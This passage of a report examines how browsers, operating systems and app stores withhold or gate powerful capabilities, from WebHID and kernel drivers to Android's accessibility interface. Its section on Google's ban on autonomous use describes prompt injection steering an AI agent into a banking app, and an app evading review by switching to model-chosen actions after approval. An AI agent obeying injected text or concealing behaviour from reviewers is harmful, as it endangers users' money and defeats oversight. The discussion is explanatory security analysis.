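In 2018, researchers showed that a website could use WebUSB to phish people who log in with a YubiKey, a small USB device that proves its owner's identity. Such security keys normally resist phishing because the browser identifies the requesting site to the key, so a response sent to a fake site doesn't work on the real one. A page that communicates with the key directly can bypass the browser's part of this check. According to Rosenthal, Google responded in Chrome 67 by blocking specific devices and device types.

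A blocklist reverses the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because web pages can reach a device until somebody discovers that they shouldn't. It also creates problems for honest developers. Rosenthal imagined someone who spends months building a web app for motion detectors, and then a browser update blocks all motion detectors.

Chrome originally gave every site access to MIDI devices through Web MIDI without asking the user. A Mozilla developer noted in Bugzilla's *Blocklist builtin Windows MIDI device* that Chromium had disabled a synthesiser built into Windows because it was "insufficiently hardened against adversarial input". The developer thought Chrome had exposed MIDI more because its developers believed the devices were rare than because they had evidence that it was safe. Google later added a permission prompt for MIDI in Chrome 124, according to Chrome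 for Developers.

The most systematic evidence comes from Trampert and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and Saarland University. They examined 22 keyboards, mice and similar devices from 15 manufacturers, including Logitech and Microsoft. On 14 of the devices, a website with WebHID access could reprogram the buttons or keys.

Many such devices can store macros, sequences of keypresses that the device sends when the user presses one button. Gamers and office workers use them as shortcuts. Chrome already blocked web pages from using the part of a keyboard or mouse that handles ordinary typing and clicking, so a page could not record what the user typed. But manufacturers had put the macro settings in a separate part, which Chrome left open. A malicious page could store its own macro there. When the user later pressed the button, the operating system would receive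 the keypresses as if the user had typed them, outside the browser's sandbox. The researchers used this to run programs of their choosing on a test computer.

When a website reprograms a device such as a mouse, the changes usually survive unplugging it, and revoking the site's permission doesn't undo them. A site that misuses a camera, by contrast, generally loses access when the user closes the tab.

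Other interfaces had similar problems. The researchers used Web MIDI to replace the internal software of a popular music controller so that it could act as a computer keyboard. They also found that a site could use Web Serial to send text messages from the mobile modem built into some business laptops, at the owner's expense.

These attacks have limits. The user must first grant the site access to the device. One of the mice could store only a single keypress, and the modem attacks need an active SIM card. Some Logitech wireless receivers accepted replacement software only if they were running a version from before 2019. Attackers could return an updated receiver to an older, flawed version, but only with a second permission. Linux blocks this kind of access by default, and macOS makes the user approve it separately for the browser. The researchers chose devices to cover a range of designs,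 so 14 out of 22 does not estimate the share of all devices that are vulnerable.

It is unclear how much the permission step protects users. Trampert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a browser game got up to 95% of participants to grant permissions. An attacker can also take over a site the user has already approved, and then no new request appears.

The draft WebHID standard made manufacturers responsible for stopping malicious apps from changing any programmable macros on their devices. Trampert and colleagues found that most of the manufacturers they studied had not done this, and they conclude that browser makers can't leave the responsibility to companies that didn't design their products for use by websites. They propose that browsers expose a device only if it carries a marker showing that its manufacturer has prepared it for the web. They tried this by changing one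 line of Chromium's code. Older hardware has no such marker, so websites would not be able to use it.

The researchers reported their findings to Logitech and the Chromium team. Logitech plans to separate its configuration functions so that browsers can block them, and the Chromium team aims to make its prompts clearer.

Mozilla's claim about hardware now looks well supported. Russell's claim is harder to test, because a mouse manufacturer's configuration program can make the same changes and can usually read the user's files as well, so a web page may well be the safer way to reprogram a mouse. But a malicious page can prompt every visitor for access, including many who would never have looked for mouse software. Refusing access protects those visitors but denies the function to people who wanted it.

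### Firefox adds a gate

Mozilla began to change its position with Web MIDI, which it had prototyped in 2017 but held back over safety concerns. In *Intent to ship*, Holley (2022) explained why Firefox 108 would include it. He wrote that MIDI devices are generally not hardened against hostile input, so the function is safe only if the user trusts the site, and browsing is not supposed to require trust. People already understand that installing software does require trust, and Firefox users could already get Web MIDI by installing an extension.

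Holley's solution was to have users grant the permission by installing an add-on. When a site requests MIDI access, Firefox generates an add-on for that site alone and offers it to the user in a dialog much like the one for other add-ons. Holley wanted to keep the "essential friction" of deciding to trust some software, without the trouble of finding the right extension. Firefox also refuses access automatically if no MIDI device is connected. Bugzilla's *Deny MIDI access if there are no MIDI devices connected* predicted that this would cut the number of people who might see nuisance prompts by about a factor of ten. Firefox waits a random time before refusing, so that sites can't easily tell from the delay whether a device is present.

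Mozilla moved from withholding the capability to gating it. The new dialog avoids part of Mozilla's earlier objection because it doesn't try to explain what a stream of bytes might do to a synthesiser. It in effect asks users whether they trust the site as much as they would trust a program. Mozilla's help page tells users to install such an add-on only if they fully trust the source, and warns that a site could physically damage a device or make irreversible changes.

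People can also misjudge which sites to trust, and the same help page warns that malicious sites may imitate well-known brands. The warning may also deter people from using harmless sites. A developer complained on Bugzilla that the first dialog says the add-on "could be used to steal your data or attack your computer". Users see this before learning what the site wants, and the developer feared it would scare them away from small independent projects.

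Web Serial came next. According to Google's *Intent to Implement*, Mozilla had started the original specification and then abandoned it, which Google took as a sign that Firefox would not support the revived version. Chrome shipped Web Serial in version 89. In December 2025, Stoll announced in *Intent to prototype* (2025) that Firefox would build it behind the same kind of add-on as Web MIDI. By April 2026, he wrote in *Intent to ship* that he was ready to turn it on for Windows, Mac and Linux. Firefox 151 came out on 19 May 2026 (MDN, *Firefox 151 release notes for developers (Stable)*, 2026).

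The first time a site requests a serial port, the user sees the add-on dialogs and then a picker. Each approval covers one site and one port. According to Mozilla's *Announcing Web Serial Support in Firefox*, sites never receive a list of connected devices, so they have little to fingerprint beyond the port the user selects. In organisations that manage Firefox through enterprise policies, Web Serial is off unless an administrator allows it.

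Mozilla's stated reasons for supporting Web Serial in Firefox were mostly about usefulness. Hobbyists, teachers and people who automate their homes could now program circuit boards and 3D printers from the browser without installing native software. Mozilla tested the feature with Adafruit, an open-source hardware company whose website loads software onto circuit boards. "Most folks won't use this API", Mozilla wrote in its launch post, but it wanted to serve the people who would. It was also optimistic about turning Web Serial into a formal standard and had proposed to do that work at the WHATWG.

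Mozilla's assessment of serial devices had hardly changed since 2020. In his December notice, Stoll repeated that they "are not generally hardened against adversarial input" and gave this as the reason for the add-on. But Mozilla now had a safeguard it considered strong enough, which it had already used for Web MIDI for more than three years. The trade press treated the decision as Mozilla backing down. *Mozilla — Finally — Adds Web Serial Support to Firefox* described it as the reversal of "a long-standing refusal", which had rested on fears that malicious sites would track users or permanently disable their devices. Mozilla did not say that those fears had been mistaken.

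Mozilla also accepted part of Russell's argument, at least for people who program circuit boards, when it listed not needing native software as a benefit. It has not done so for every device, and Web Platform DX's *WebUSB* still records Firefox's position on that interface as negative. Mozilla's announcements include no data on how people respond to the add-on dialogs, so the release is not evidence that the dialogs lead people to refuse access when they should. Users may click through them without reading, as most did with Android's old permissions list.

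Apple has not followed. In *(Anti Tracking) Unsupported API's Compromise Request*, Hamilton (2022) asked WebKit's developers whether there was a middle ground for the functions they had declined, but the request was closed as invalid. Web Serial and Web MIDI remain on WebKit's list of declined functions. A Mac owner who wants to program a circuit board from a website can now use Chrome or Firefox, but not Safari.

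## Which powers do operating systems keep from ordinary apps?

When people install a program to do something that browsers block websites from doing, the operating system determines what that program can do. Phone operating systems placed strict limits on apps from the start. Apple and Microsoft have spent years trying to bring similar limits to desktops, where people already relied on software that the limits would break.

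Some of these refusals have lasted much better than others. This may be because a refusal lasts when the platform supplies a narrower function that does the same job, which gives developers less reason to fight the refusal or work around it.

### New machine code on the iPhone

An ordinary iPhone app can't generate new machine code (instructions that the processor runs directly) and then run it. Apple enforces this limit through code signing. Every app carries a digital signature calculated from its code, and iOS won't run code that the signature doesn't cover, including any instructions the app writes while it is running.

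The signature also covers the app's entitlements. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, these control an app's access to user information and to features such as iCloud. If an attacker adds an entitlement to a copy of an app, the signature no longer matches. Apple's system programs use entitlements too, so a program that would otherwise have to run as root, the account that can do anything, can hold just the one right it needs. An attacker who takes over the program then gains much less.

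The processor helps enforce the rule about machine code. iOS divides memory into pages and marks some as non-executable, so the processor won't run anything stored there. An app can get a page that is both writable and executable only if it has an entitlement that Apple reserves for its own software. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks for this entitlement, allows only one request for such a page, and puts the page at a random address.

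Safari uses this exception because websites deliver their scripts as text. A just-in-time compiler translates that text into machine code while the page is running, which makes the scripts much faster. Apple's *Protecting code compiled just in time* explains that an attacker who can write to executable memory can run any code they like. In an app without such memory, an attacker who exploits a bug can only reuse pieces of code that are already there.

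Gaynor wrote in *The mysterious case of (deny dynamic-code-generation)* (2018) that no iOS process except Safari could create new executable pages. Apple is less strict on the Mac. Its *Allow Unsigned Executable Memory Entitlement* describes a right that developers can use in rare cases, such as patching C code.

Most iPhone apps lose little, because Apple offers a replacement. An app that can't generate machine code itself can still show web pages quickly by embedding WebKit, which runs them in a separate process that has the compiler. This doesn't help apps that need a compiler for something else. UTM SE, which runs other operating systems on an iPhone, has to interpret their instructions instead, which is slower.

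The replacement also didn't satisfy companies that wanted to use their own browser engines. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, forced Apple to open just-in-time compilation to these companies in March 2024. Apple (2024) complied, but warned of "unavoidable increased privacy and security threats". Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* requires developers to apply for an entitlement and distribute the browser only in the EU. The engine must pass 90% of a standard set of web tests, measured against the best-performing browser, and code that handles web content must use languages or features that prevent common memory errors. Developers should fix most vulnerabilities within 30 days. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in Japan* describes a similar exception from iOS 26.2, with extra memory protections.

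This moved the capability from Apple's own software to reviewed apps, but at first it made no practical difference. Tsai's *DMA Compliance* quotes the commentator John Gruber, who in November 2025 counted "exactly zero" iOS browsers using another engine. One suggested reason was that no browser maker thought the EU market justified maintaining a separate version.

### Permissions that only the device maker can grant

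Android sorts permissions by protection level, and the level determines whether the user has any say.

| Level | Example | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Connecting to the internet | Android grants it at installation without asking |
| Dangerous | Using the camera, reading contacts | The user answers a prompt and can revoke the permission later |
| Signature | Sending taps and keystrokes to other apps | Whoever holds the right signing key |

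Android grants a signature permission only to apps signed with the same key as the software that defined the permission. Android itself defines the most powerful of these permissions, and each device maker signs its version of Android with its own platform key. A Samsung phone therefore grants these permissions to software Samsung has signed, and never shows the user a dialog about them.

Users also have no say over normal permissions, in this case because Google considers the risk low. That is debatable for internet access, which is a normal permission. A user can refuse to share their contacts with an app, but once they agree, Android has no permission prompt that lets them stop the app from sending the contacts elsewhere.

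Android's signature level is less strict than its name suggests. Device makers can give some of these permissions to privileged apps, which they preinstall and list by name. Users can turn on others, such as the permission to draw over other apps, in the phone's settings, so Android gates these permissions rather than withholding them.

Android offers apps a narrower version of some permissions it withholds. Only the device maker's software and privileged apps can install other apps silently, but an independent app store can request an installation, which the user must confirm. Since Android 12, under certain conditions, the user no longer has to confirm each update to an app that the store installed. Users of independent stores get most of the convenience of silent installation, but a game still can't install software without their knowledge.

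These restrictions depend on device makers keeping their signing keys secret. In 2022, Google disclosed that attackers had signed malware with the platform keys of several manufacturers, including Samsung and LG. Android could not distinguish the malware from the manufacturers' own software.

### Files that a Mac's administrator cannot change

The root account could traditionally change any file on a Mac, so a malicious installer could too once the user typed an administrator's password. In 2015 Apple introduced System Integrity Protection (SIP), which The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* describes as protecting system folders and files even from root. The kernel enforces this whichever account a program runs under, with exceptions for Apple's own signed software, such as the system updater.

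A Mac's owner can turn off System Integrity Protection (SIP), but only by restarting the computer into its recovery system and typing a command there. An ordinary program can't do this for them. A scammer could still talk the owner through the steps, but that is much harder than getting them to click "Allow".

SIP protects the operating system but not personal files such as tax returns. Apple protects those with Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which took its present form in 2018. TCC restricts access to locations including the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage and removable disks, even for programs the user has chosen to run. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* says apps also need the user's permission to control other apps or use accessibility functions, since they could otherwise get around the file protections.

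The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* used a small test app to trace how macOS controls access to protected folders. When an app tries to list the files in Documents, a system process intercepts the request and passes it to TCC, the macOS privacy system. TCC checks whether the user has given the app Full Disk Access, which covers all protected locations. If not, it checks whether the app has permission to use that folder. If the app has neither, the user sees a prompt, and TCC records a "yes" for later requests.

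Users can also give an app access to a folder by selecting it in the system's file picker. macOS then bypasses TCC and attaches a hidden marker to the folder, which the kernel checks on later requests. TCC's settings don't reflect these markers, so they can show that an app has no access to a folder it can still read. The Eclectic Light Company calls this a feature of access by intent. But it is the kind of remembered decision Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, because someone who switches off an app's access in the settings will reasonably think it has ended.

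Full Disk Access also weakens the system because turning it on is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble reaching a folder, and people may then leave it on. TCC applies the Terminal app's permissions to commands the user runs in Terminal, so an AI agent running there can inherit access that the user gave for another purpose.

Since macOS 15, users had seen a prompt when an app tried to read data belonging to another developer's app. macOS 27, released in 2026, blocks such access without a prompt, and users can allow it only in the settings, according to Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. Backup programs can therefore miss files, and two apps that used to share data can stop doing so if one of them is sold to another company. Crosley recommends the file picker for importing data, but it works poorly for backup programs, which have to read everything.

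Apple also protected the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps that don't run in its sandbox. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a developer who found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, while the folder of MacPass, a password manager, was unprotected. A commenter complained that the Firefox folder contains files meant for people to edit and that there was no way to opt out. It is too early to tell whether Apple will keep these restrictions.

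### The kernel

All of these protections depend on the kernel. Code inside it can read any program's memory and bypass the checks that restrict other programs, and a bug there can crash the whole computer. Hardware drivers ran in the kernel, and so did security products, whose makers wanted to see every program start and every file open before malware could act. Running in the kernel also made these products harder for malware to switch off.

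Some security products changed the kernel's table of system calls so that, for example, a request to open a file went through their own code first. Malware used the same technique to hide. In 2005, Microsoft added Kernel Patch Protection to 64-bit Windows. It periodically checks the table and other important structures, and deliberately crashes the computer if something has changed them.

McAfee and Symantec objected the following year, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. They argued that they could no longer provide some protections, and that Microsoft was shutting them out while selling its own security products. McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*. Sophos disagreed, saying its products didn't need to patch the kernel. Microsoft kept the ban on patching, but in October 2006, after talks with the European Commission, it promised the vendors supported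 functions, which it shipped in Vista's first service pack in 2008. These let a security driver receive a notification when a program was starting and block the program.

The episode fits the idea that a platform can withhold a capability for longer if it offers a replacement. But the restriction was quite narrow, since vendors could still run their own drivers in the kernel. It was also hard to enforce, because Kernel Patch Protection ran with the same privileges as the drivers it was checking. For a similar reason, Barth warned designers not to treat web pages within a single origin differently from one another. Researchers published a way around Kernel Patch Protection before the end of 2005.

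Apple tried to move other companies' code out of the kernel altogether. Developers had long used kernel extensions to add functions to macOS. In 2019 Apple introduced system extensions, which do similar jobs but run as ordinary processes, with separate frameworks for hardware drivers, network filters and security products. A security product can hold up a program's launch until it returns a decision. If the product takes too long to respond, macOS terminates the product and continues without it.

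Apple then gradually made the old extensions harder to use. On Macs with Apple's own processors, the user has to restart into the recovery system and lower the computer's security level before installing one. A comparison by the security company Elastic found Apple's security framework simpler to use than Windows drivers but more limited, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. Developers need an entitlement from Apple to use the framework.

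Apple's replacement for network filters that ran as kernel extensions initially had a serious gap. In macOS Big Sur (2020), Apple exempted more than 50 of its own programs from other companies' filters. The security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware could get past a firewall by sending data through an exempt program. Apple removed the exemption in early 2021 but didn't make kernel extensions easier to use again.

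### CrowdStrike and the move out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft left security drivers in the Windows kernel, and in July 2024 one of them crashed computers worldwide. The driver is part of Falcon, a product of the security company CrowdStrike, and it reads small files that CrowdStrike regularly sends out to describe new threats. One file relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, so the driver tried to read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and people had to repair them by hand.

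Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Macs kept working because the faulty file was only for Windows, so this isn't evidence for Apple's design.

Microsoft met security vendors that September. In *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, Watkiss described the meeting from Sophos's side as an early discussion rather than a policy session. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported that in July 2025 Microsoft would give its security partners a private preview of a replacement. Microsoft released the finished version, the Windows endpoint security platform, on 17 November 2026, more than two years after the crash.

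Security products can use the platform from user mode, the restricted mode ordinary programs run in. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), the first version lets them monitor and block activity involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks system resources. Network traffic isn't on this list, but text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2025) describes a separate platform for filtering it that Microsoft has offered since Vista.

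The new platform still has a kernel component, but Microsoft writes it. DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, reverse-engineered the software and found a driver written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Security products send the driver rules, and it can then block program launches or file operations. It also checks which programs are allowed to send it rules.

This design could still allow a failure like CrowdStrike's, which began when a kernel driver mishandled a data file, because Microsoft's driver also takes in data from security vendors. But Microsoft now has one shared driver to test instead of one from each vendor, and it has added ways for Windows to recover if a rule causes problems during start-up.

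By late 2026, security vendors had only begun to move their products out of the Windows kernel. Microsoft listed eight products that would use its new platform, including its own Defender. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint were due by the end of the year, and the other six in the first half of 2027, with Defender only in preview. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, called the transition partial. CrowdStrike said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" its customers already had. Microsoft has therefore supplied a replacement for kernel access but has not yet taken that access away from these companies.

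Attackers keep installing genuine, signed drivers that Windows trusts and exploiting known flaws in them to disable security software. Guardsix's *BYOVD* cites March 2026 research by the security company ESET, which found that 54 of about 90 tools for disabling security products worked this way, using 35 signed drivers between them. Moving security products into user mode doesn't solve this, because Windows still has to accept drivers for other purposes.

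Giret (2026) reported in *Microsoft Will Soon Enable Memory Integrity Protection on Eligible Windows 11 PCs* that Microsoft would also turn on a feature that prevents unverified code from running in the kernel. The feature resembles Apple's rule for iPhone apps and has a similar limit, since a flawed driver with a valid signature can still pass the check.

### When a replacement is not enough, or not needed

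Apple's System Integrity Protection (SIP) shows that a restriction can last even when some of the programs it blocks have no replacement. When SIP arrived, it blocked programs that inserted their own code into Finder, the Mac's file manager. Apple had already created a narrower extension that let services such as Dropbox show whether a file had finished syncing, but it had nothing comparable for TotalFinder, which added tabs and other features throughout Finder. TotalFinder's users had to turn off part of SIP or give up the program, and Apple kept the restriction anyway. Too few people depended on such programs to put much pressure on Apple.

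iPhone browser engines are a different kind of counterexample. The engine Apple provided worked well for most apps, but lawmakers still forced an exception because rival browser makers had to depend on a competitor's engine. Security vendors had raised a similar worry about Microsoft in 2006. Cimpanu thinks Microsoft involved vendors in designing the new platform partly to avoid accusations of favouring Defender.

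The replacement an operating system offers for a withheld power can also be too broad. Android withholds the permission to send taps and keystrokes to other apps, but an app can get much of the same power through the accessibility interface, which Google provides for disabled users.

These few cases can't show how much replacements matter, because platform makers are most likely to build one when many people need the capability, which is also when a refusal meets the most resistance. A refusal without a replacement may last simply because hardly anyone wanted the capability. It is better to compare a single dispute before and after the replacement arrives. In the dispute over Kernel Patch Protection, for example, the vendors' complaints about patching became much weaker once Microsoft gave them a supported way to do the same work.

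## What do app stores refuse that software cannot block by itself?

A screen reader for blind people has to read the screen in any app and press buttons for the user. A banking trojan, which is malware that steals money through the victim's banking app, needs to do the same things. Android provides both functions through its accessibility interface, AccessibilityService, and cannot distinguish an app that uses them to help the user from one that uses them to steal.

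A technical refusal, such as the iPhone's block on new machine code, applies regardless of what an app would use the capability for. A purpose-based refusal allows a capability for some uses and forbids it for others. Software can't enforce that alone when allowed and forbidden uses produce the same requests, so a person has to judge what the app is for. On phones, the company that runs the app store does most of this reviewing. Because the capability stays in the operating system, the refusal covers only apps that come through the store. It also works only if the reviewer judges correctly.

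### Review, declarations and removal

App stores review apps before users can get them. A store may also require the developer to declare why an app needs a sensitive capability. If an app turns out to break the rules, the store can remove it or close the developer's account.

Google uses all of these to limit access to text messages and call logs. Android lets apps ask the user for access to both, but under the store's rules, an app may ask for text messages only if the user has already made it the phone's default messaging app or assistant, according to Google's *Preview* of its April 2026 policy changes. For call logs, it must be the default phone app or assistant. Google rarely makes exceptions to these requirements, and an app that loses its default status must stop using the permission immediately.

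Google also forbids developers to obtain the same data by other means, such as a different permission. A store can ban a result however an app achieves it, including by routes that a sandbox leaves open because its designers don't know about them. But the store then has to detect apps that break the ban.

Apple's rule against downloaded code covers a gap in code signing. An app can contain an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out instructions in a language such as JavaScript. The processor treats those instructions as data, so code signing does not stop them. An app could pass review and later download a script that gives it new functions. Apple's guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality", with a limited exception for educational apps if users can view and edit all the source code. Google's equivalent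 rule, in its *Device and Network Abuse* policy, is looser. It exempts code in an interpreter that has only indirect access to Android's functions, although such code must still not allow violations of the store's other policies.

In March 2026, Apple was applying guideline 2.5.2 to apps that generate code. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) relayed a report that Apple had blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, which let people build software by describing what they want to a language model. Replit displayed generated apps inside its own app, and it expected Apple to approve its update if it opened them in an external browser instead. The generated program would be the same, but it would no longer run as part of an app that Apple had reviewed. Apple's reviewers indicated that they would probably approve Vibecode's update if the app stopped generating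 software for Apple devices.

Apple said it had no rule specifically against vibe coding apps and had stayed in contact with the developer. A blogger asked in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* why Apple was blocking only the updates if the apps had always broken a long-standing rule. Developers can't test how a reviewer will interpret a guideline next year the way they can test their code against a technical limit.

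### What an accessibility service can see and do

An accessibility service runs in the background once the user switches it on. Android notifies it of events such as the user clicking a link or opening a window. It can also read the contents of the screen and make gestures in other apps. Google intends the interface for screen readers, Braille displays, voice control, and systems that let people with motor impairments operate a phone with physical switches.

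A trojan first has to persuade the user to turn on the accessibility service. In one case described in Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse*, the malware posed as a Google security page. Once it has access, a trojan can record passwords, read the login codes that banks send, and make transfers in the bank's own app. It can also grant itself further permissions, as The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) explains. Permission prompts then offer little protection, because they rely on a person pressing the button. According to Google's *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026), malware can also use the service to block its own removal.

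There is good evidence that criminals do this. Heise's *Android 17* names the Anatsa trojan and the Copybara malware, and Help Net Security names two newer examples, DroidLock and Albiriox. Lee calls abuse of the interface "a primary vector" for fraud and scams, though this doesn't establish how many people lose money to it.

### Google threatens a ban and retreats

In November 2017 Google began telling developers to show how their apps used accessibility services to help people with disabilities. Wccftech's *Google To Discard Apps That Use Accessibility Services Not Designed For Users* reproduced the notice sent to the developer of a battery-saving app. The notice gave the developer 30 days to comply or remove the app's request for the service. If the developer did neither, Google might remove the app.

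Many popular apps used the interface for other purposes. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services not aimed at disabled* listed the password manager LastPass and the phone automation app Tasker. Developers protested, and in December Google suspended the 30-day deadline. In an email that Android Police published in full, Google said it was evaluating "responsible and innovative uses" and invited developers to describe theirs. In the meantime, they would have to tell users why their apps needed the service. In March 2026, Heise wrote that Google had apparently never carried out its 2017 threat.

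In *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design*, the developer CommonsWare accepted Google's reasoning, because approving the apps with a legitimate need is easier than finding every malicious one. But in Android 8.0, Google had recently added a function to the accessibility interface that let apps detect swipes across the fingerprint sensor. The swipes revealed nothing sensitive, yet the new policy would keep most apps from using the function. CommonsWare argued that platform makers should keep harmless functions separate from dangerous ones, so that a later ban affects only the dangerous ones.

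Separating the functions would have made the 2017 ban less disruptive, but the store would still have had to judge each app's purpose, because a screen reader needs the most dangerous functions in full.

### Declarations instead of a ban

Google tried again in 2021. By then, recommended alternatives existed for many features that developers had built on the accessibility interface, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Google first planned to start on 15 October, but its current guidance lists 3 November.

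Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* limits the label "accessibility tool" to apps whose main purpose is to support people with disabilities. The developer of such an app sets a flag called isAccessibilityTool, tells Google which disabilities the app serves, and supplies a short video of the service in use. Google excludes password managers, antivirus software, automation tools and assistants from this category, so a general voice assistant doesn't qualify even if it sometimes helps people who can't use their hands.

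Apps in the second group could still use the interface if they explained inside the app what data they collected and why, and got the user's explicit consent. Developers also had to send Google a video showing this process, including what happened if the user refused. These requirements replaced the ban Google had threatened. Google later barred apps from using the interface to record the audio of calls, according to its *Upcoming new policies*.

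### The ban on autonomous use

Since 28 January 2026, Google has explicitly barred apps from using the accessibility interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google's October 2025 *Preview* of the change presented it as a clarification of existing rules. Its stated reasons were that such apps could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge.

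Google still permits automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, such as "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". A Tasker user can therefore have the phone open a map whenever it connects to the car. Verified accessibility tools may also act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping people with disabilities.

The line between scripts and autonomous software makes sense for security. Whoever writes a script can know in advance what it will do, and an incoming message may trigger the script but can't add a step to it. An AI agent chooses its steps partly from what it reads on the screen, so a prompt injection in one message could lead it to act in the user's banking app. A reviewer who watches the agent complete one task also learns little about what it will do when it reads different text.

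Some cases remain unclear. If a user asks an agent to book a taxi, a developer might argue that the user, not the app, initiated the task. But Google's exception for scripts wouldn't cover an agent that chooses its own steps in the taxi app, because it isn't following a fixed script. A script that always asks a language model to write a reply and then sends it is harder to classify, because the wording varies even though the steps are fixed.

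Google exempts accessibility tools because their users need them more and may have no other way to use a phone. An agent that operates a phone for someone who can't use their hands is still as exposed to prompt injection as any other agent.

The ban applies to only one interface, so agents can still operate on Android. Apps can offer them specific functions through a separate route, and in July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to let rival assistants act in apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*).

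### Android 17 adds a technical block

Google has also added a technical restriction for users who turn on Advanced Protection, a set of strict security settings introduced in Android 16 for people such as journalists and elected officials. In Android 17, this mode blocks the accessibility interface for every app that isn't a verified accessibility tool and revokes any access those apps already have. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* describes a March 2026 test of a beta version with dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating pop-ups, which could not be granted access while the mode was on.

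| App | Can it use the interface under Google Play's rules? | Can it do so with Advanced Protection on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen reader | Yes, after a declaration | Yes |
| Password manager | Yes, with a declaration and the user's consent | No |
| Automation tool that runs fixed scripts | Yes, with a declaration and the user's consent | No |
| General AI agent that plans its own steps | No | No |
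| AI agent built for people with disabilities | Yes, if verified as an accessibility tool | Yes |

Android enforces this block, but someone still has to judge what an app is for. The operating system recognises an accessibility tool by the isAccessibilityTool flag, which developers set themselves. Unlike an iPhone entitlement, the flag is unreliable unless someone checks it. Advanced Protection also stops users from installing apps from unknown sources, which makes it harder for a trojan to set the flag and avoid review.

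Users can turn the mode off, and Heise found that the message announcing the block offers a way to do so. In December 2026 Google added a three-hour pause, after which protection resumes automatically. Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, also announced that organisations could turn the mode on for the phones they manage. The pause makes someone who briefly needs a blocked app less likely to leave the protection off for good. But a scammer who can persuade a victim to turn on an accessibility service may be able to talk them through pausing the mode first.

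### The cost to password managers and automation tools

Password managers and automation tools have legitimate uses for the accessibility interface. Bitwarden uses it to find the fields in a login form, and Tasker uses it to automate tasks across several apps, which Android's sandbox otherwise prevents. If Google had carried out its 2017 threat, users of both apps would have lost useful features because criminals had abused the same interface.

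This objection was strong against the 2017 ban but is weaker against the rules Google later adopted. Password managers can still use the interface if they declare it and get consent, and since Android 8.0 they have also had a separate function for filling in forms. Tasker can still run its users' scripts. The ban on autonomous use mostly affects developers who want to build an agent on top of other people's apps.

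The objection still applies to Advanced Protection. A journalist who turns it on may lose some of a password manager's features, even though careful password use matters more for journalists than for most people. Google could limit this loss by admitting particular password managers after a stricter review. However, attackers could imitate or take over any app it admits, and a password manager would be an especially valuable target. The stricter rule seems reasonable for a mode that people choose because they expect targeted attacks.

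### How much does review catch?

In 2025, Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies and banned over 80,000 developer accounts, according to TechRepublic's *Google Blocked 1.75M Harmful Apps From Play Store in 2025* (2026). Android Authority reported that Google also stopped 255,000 apps from getting sensitive data they didn't need. Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in a year, according to Rijo's *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (2026).

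These totals show that the companies catch many developers who try to break the rules, but not what share of rule-breaking apps gets through. If Google blocked twice as many apps next year, its reviewers might have improved, or attackers might have submitted twice as many bad apps. A better test would be to secretly submit a set of harmful apps and count how many the store approved.

The number of submissions makes careful review difficult. In June 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) cited Apple's figure of more than 1,000 apps submitted every hour. If a person spent ten minutes on each app, a number assumed here for illustration, Apple would need about 167 reviewers working at all times. Google increasingly uses AI to review apps, which helps with the volume but doesn't make it easier to tell an app's purpose from its code.

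An app can also follow the rules during review and break them afterwards. Apple restated its ban on this in October 2026 in a new guideline, 2.5.19. One of its examples was apps that hide a function for making fake nude images of real people until after approval. An app could evade Google's ban on autonomous use in the same way, by showing reviewers a fixed script and later taking its instructions from a language model on the developer's server. On the phone, taps look the same whether a script or a model chooses them.

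Store rules don't bind apps that users install from elsewhere, so Google has added technical limits for those. According to The Hacker News, these limits block such apps from turning on accessibility services and stop users from granting accessibility access during a phone call, when a scammer may be telling them what to press. From 2027, users will also have to wait 24 hours to install an unverified app from outside the store, according to *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide* (Bonggolto, 2026). The delay applies without anyone having to judge what the app is for, and it gives a victim time to hang up and ask somebody else.

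## What happens when a platform takes back a capability it once gave?

In 2017, Google threatened to take Android's accessibility interface away from apps that did not serve disabled people, but backed down when developers protested. Other platform makers have carried out similar withdrawals, at very different speeds. Browser makers took years to remove plug-ins, but they switched off a function called SharedArrayBuffer within days. The pace seems to depend more on how many people already rely on a capability than on how dangerous it is.

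### Browser plug-ins

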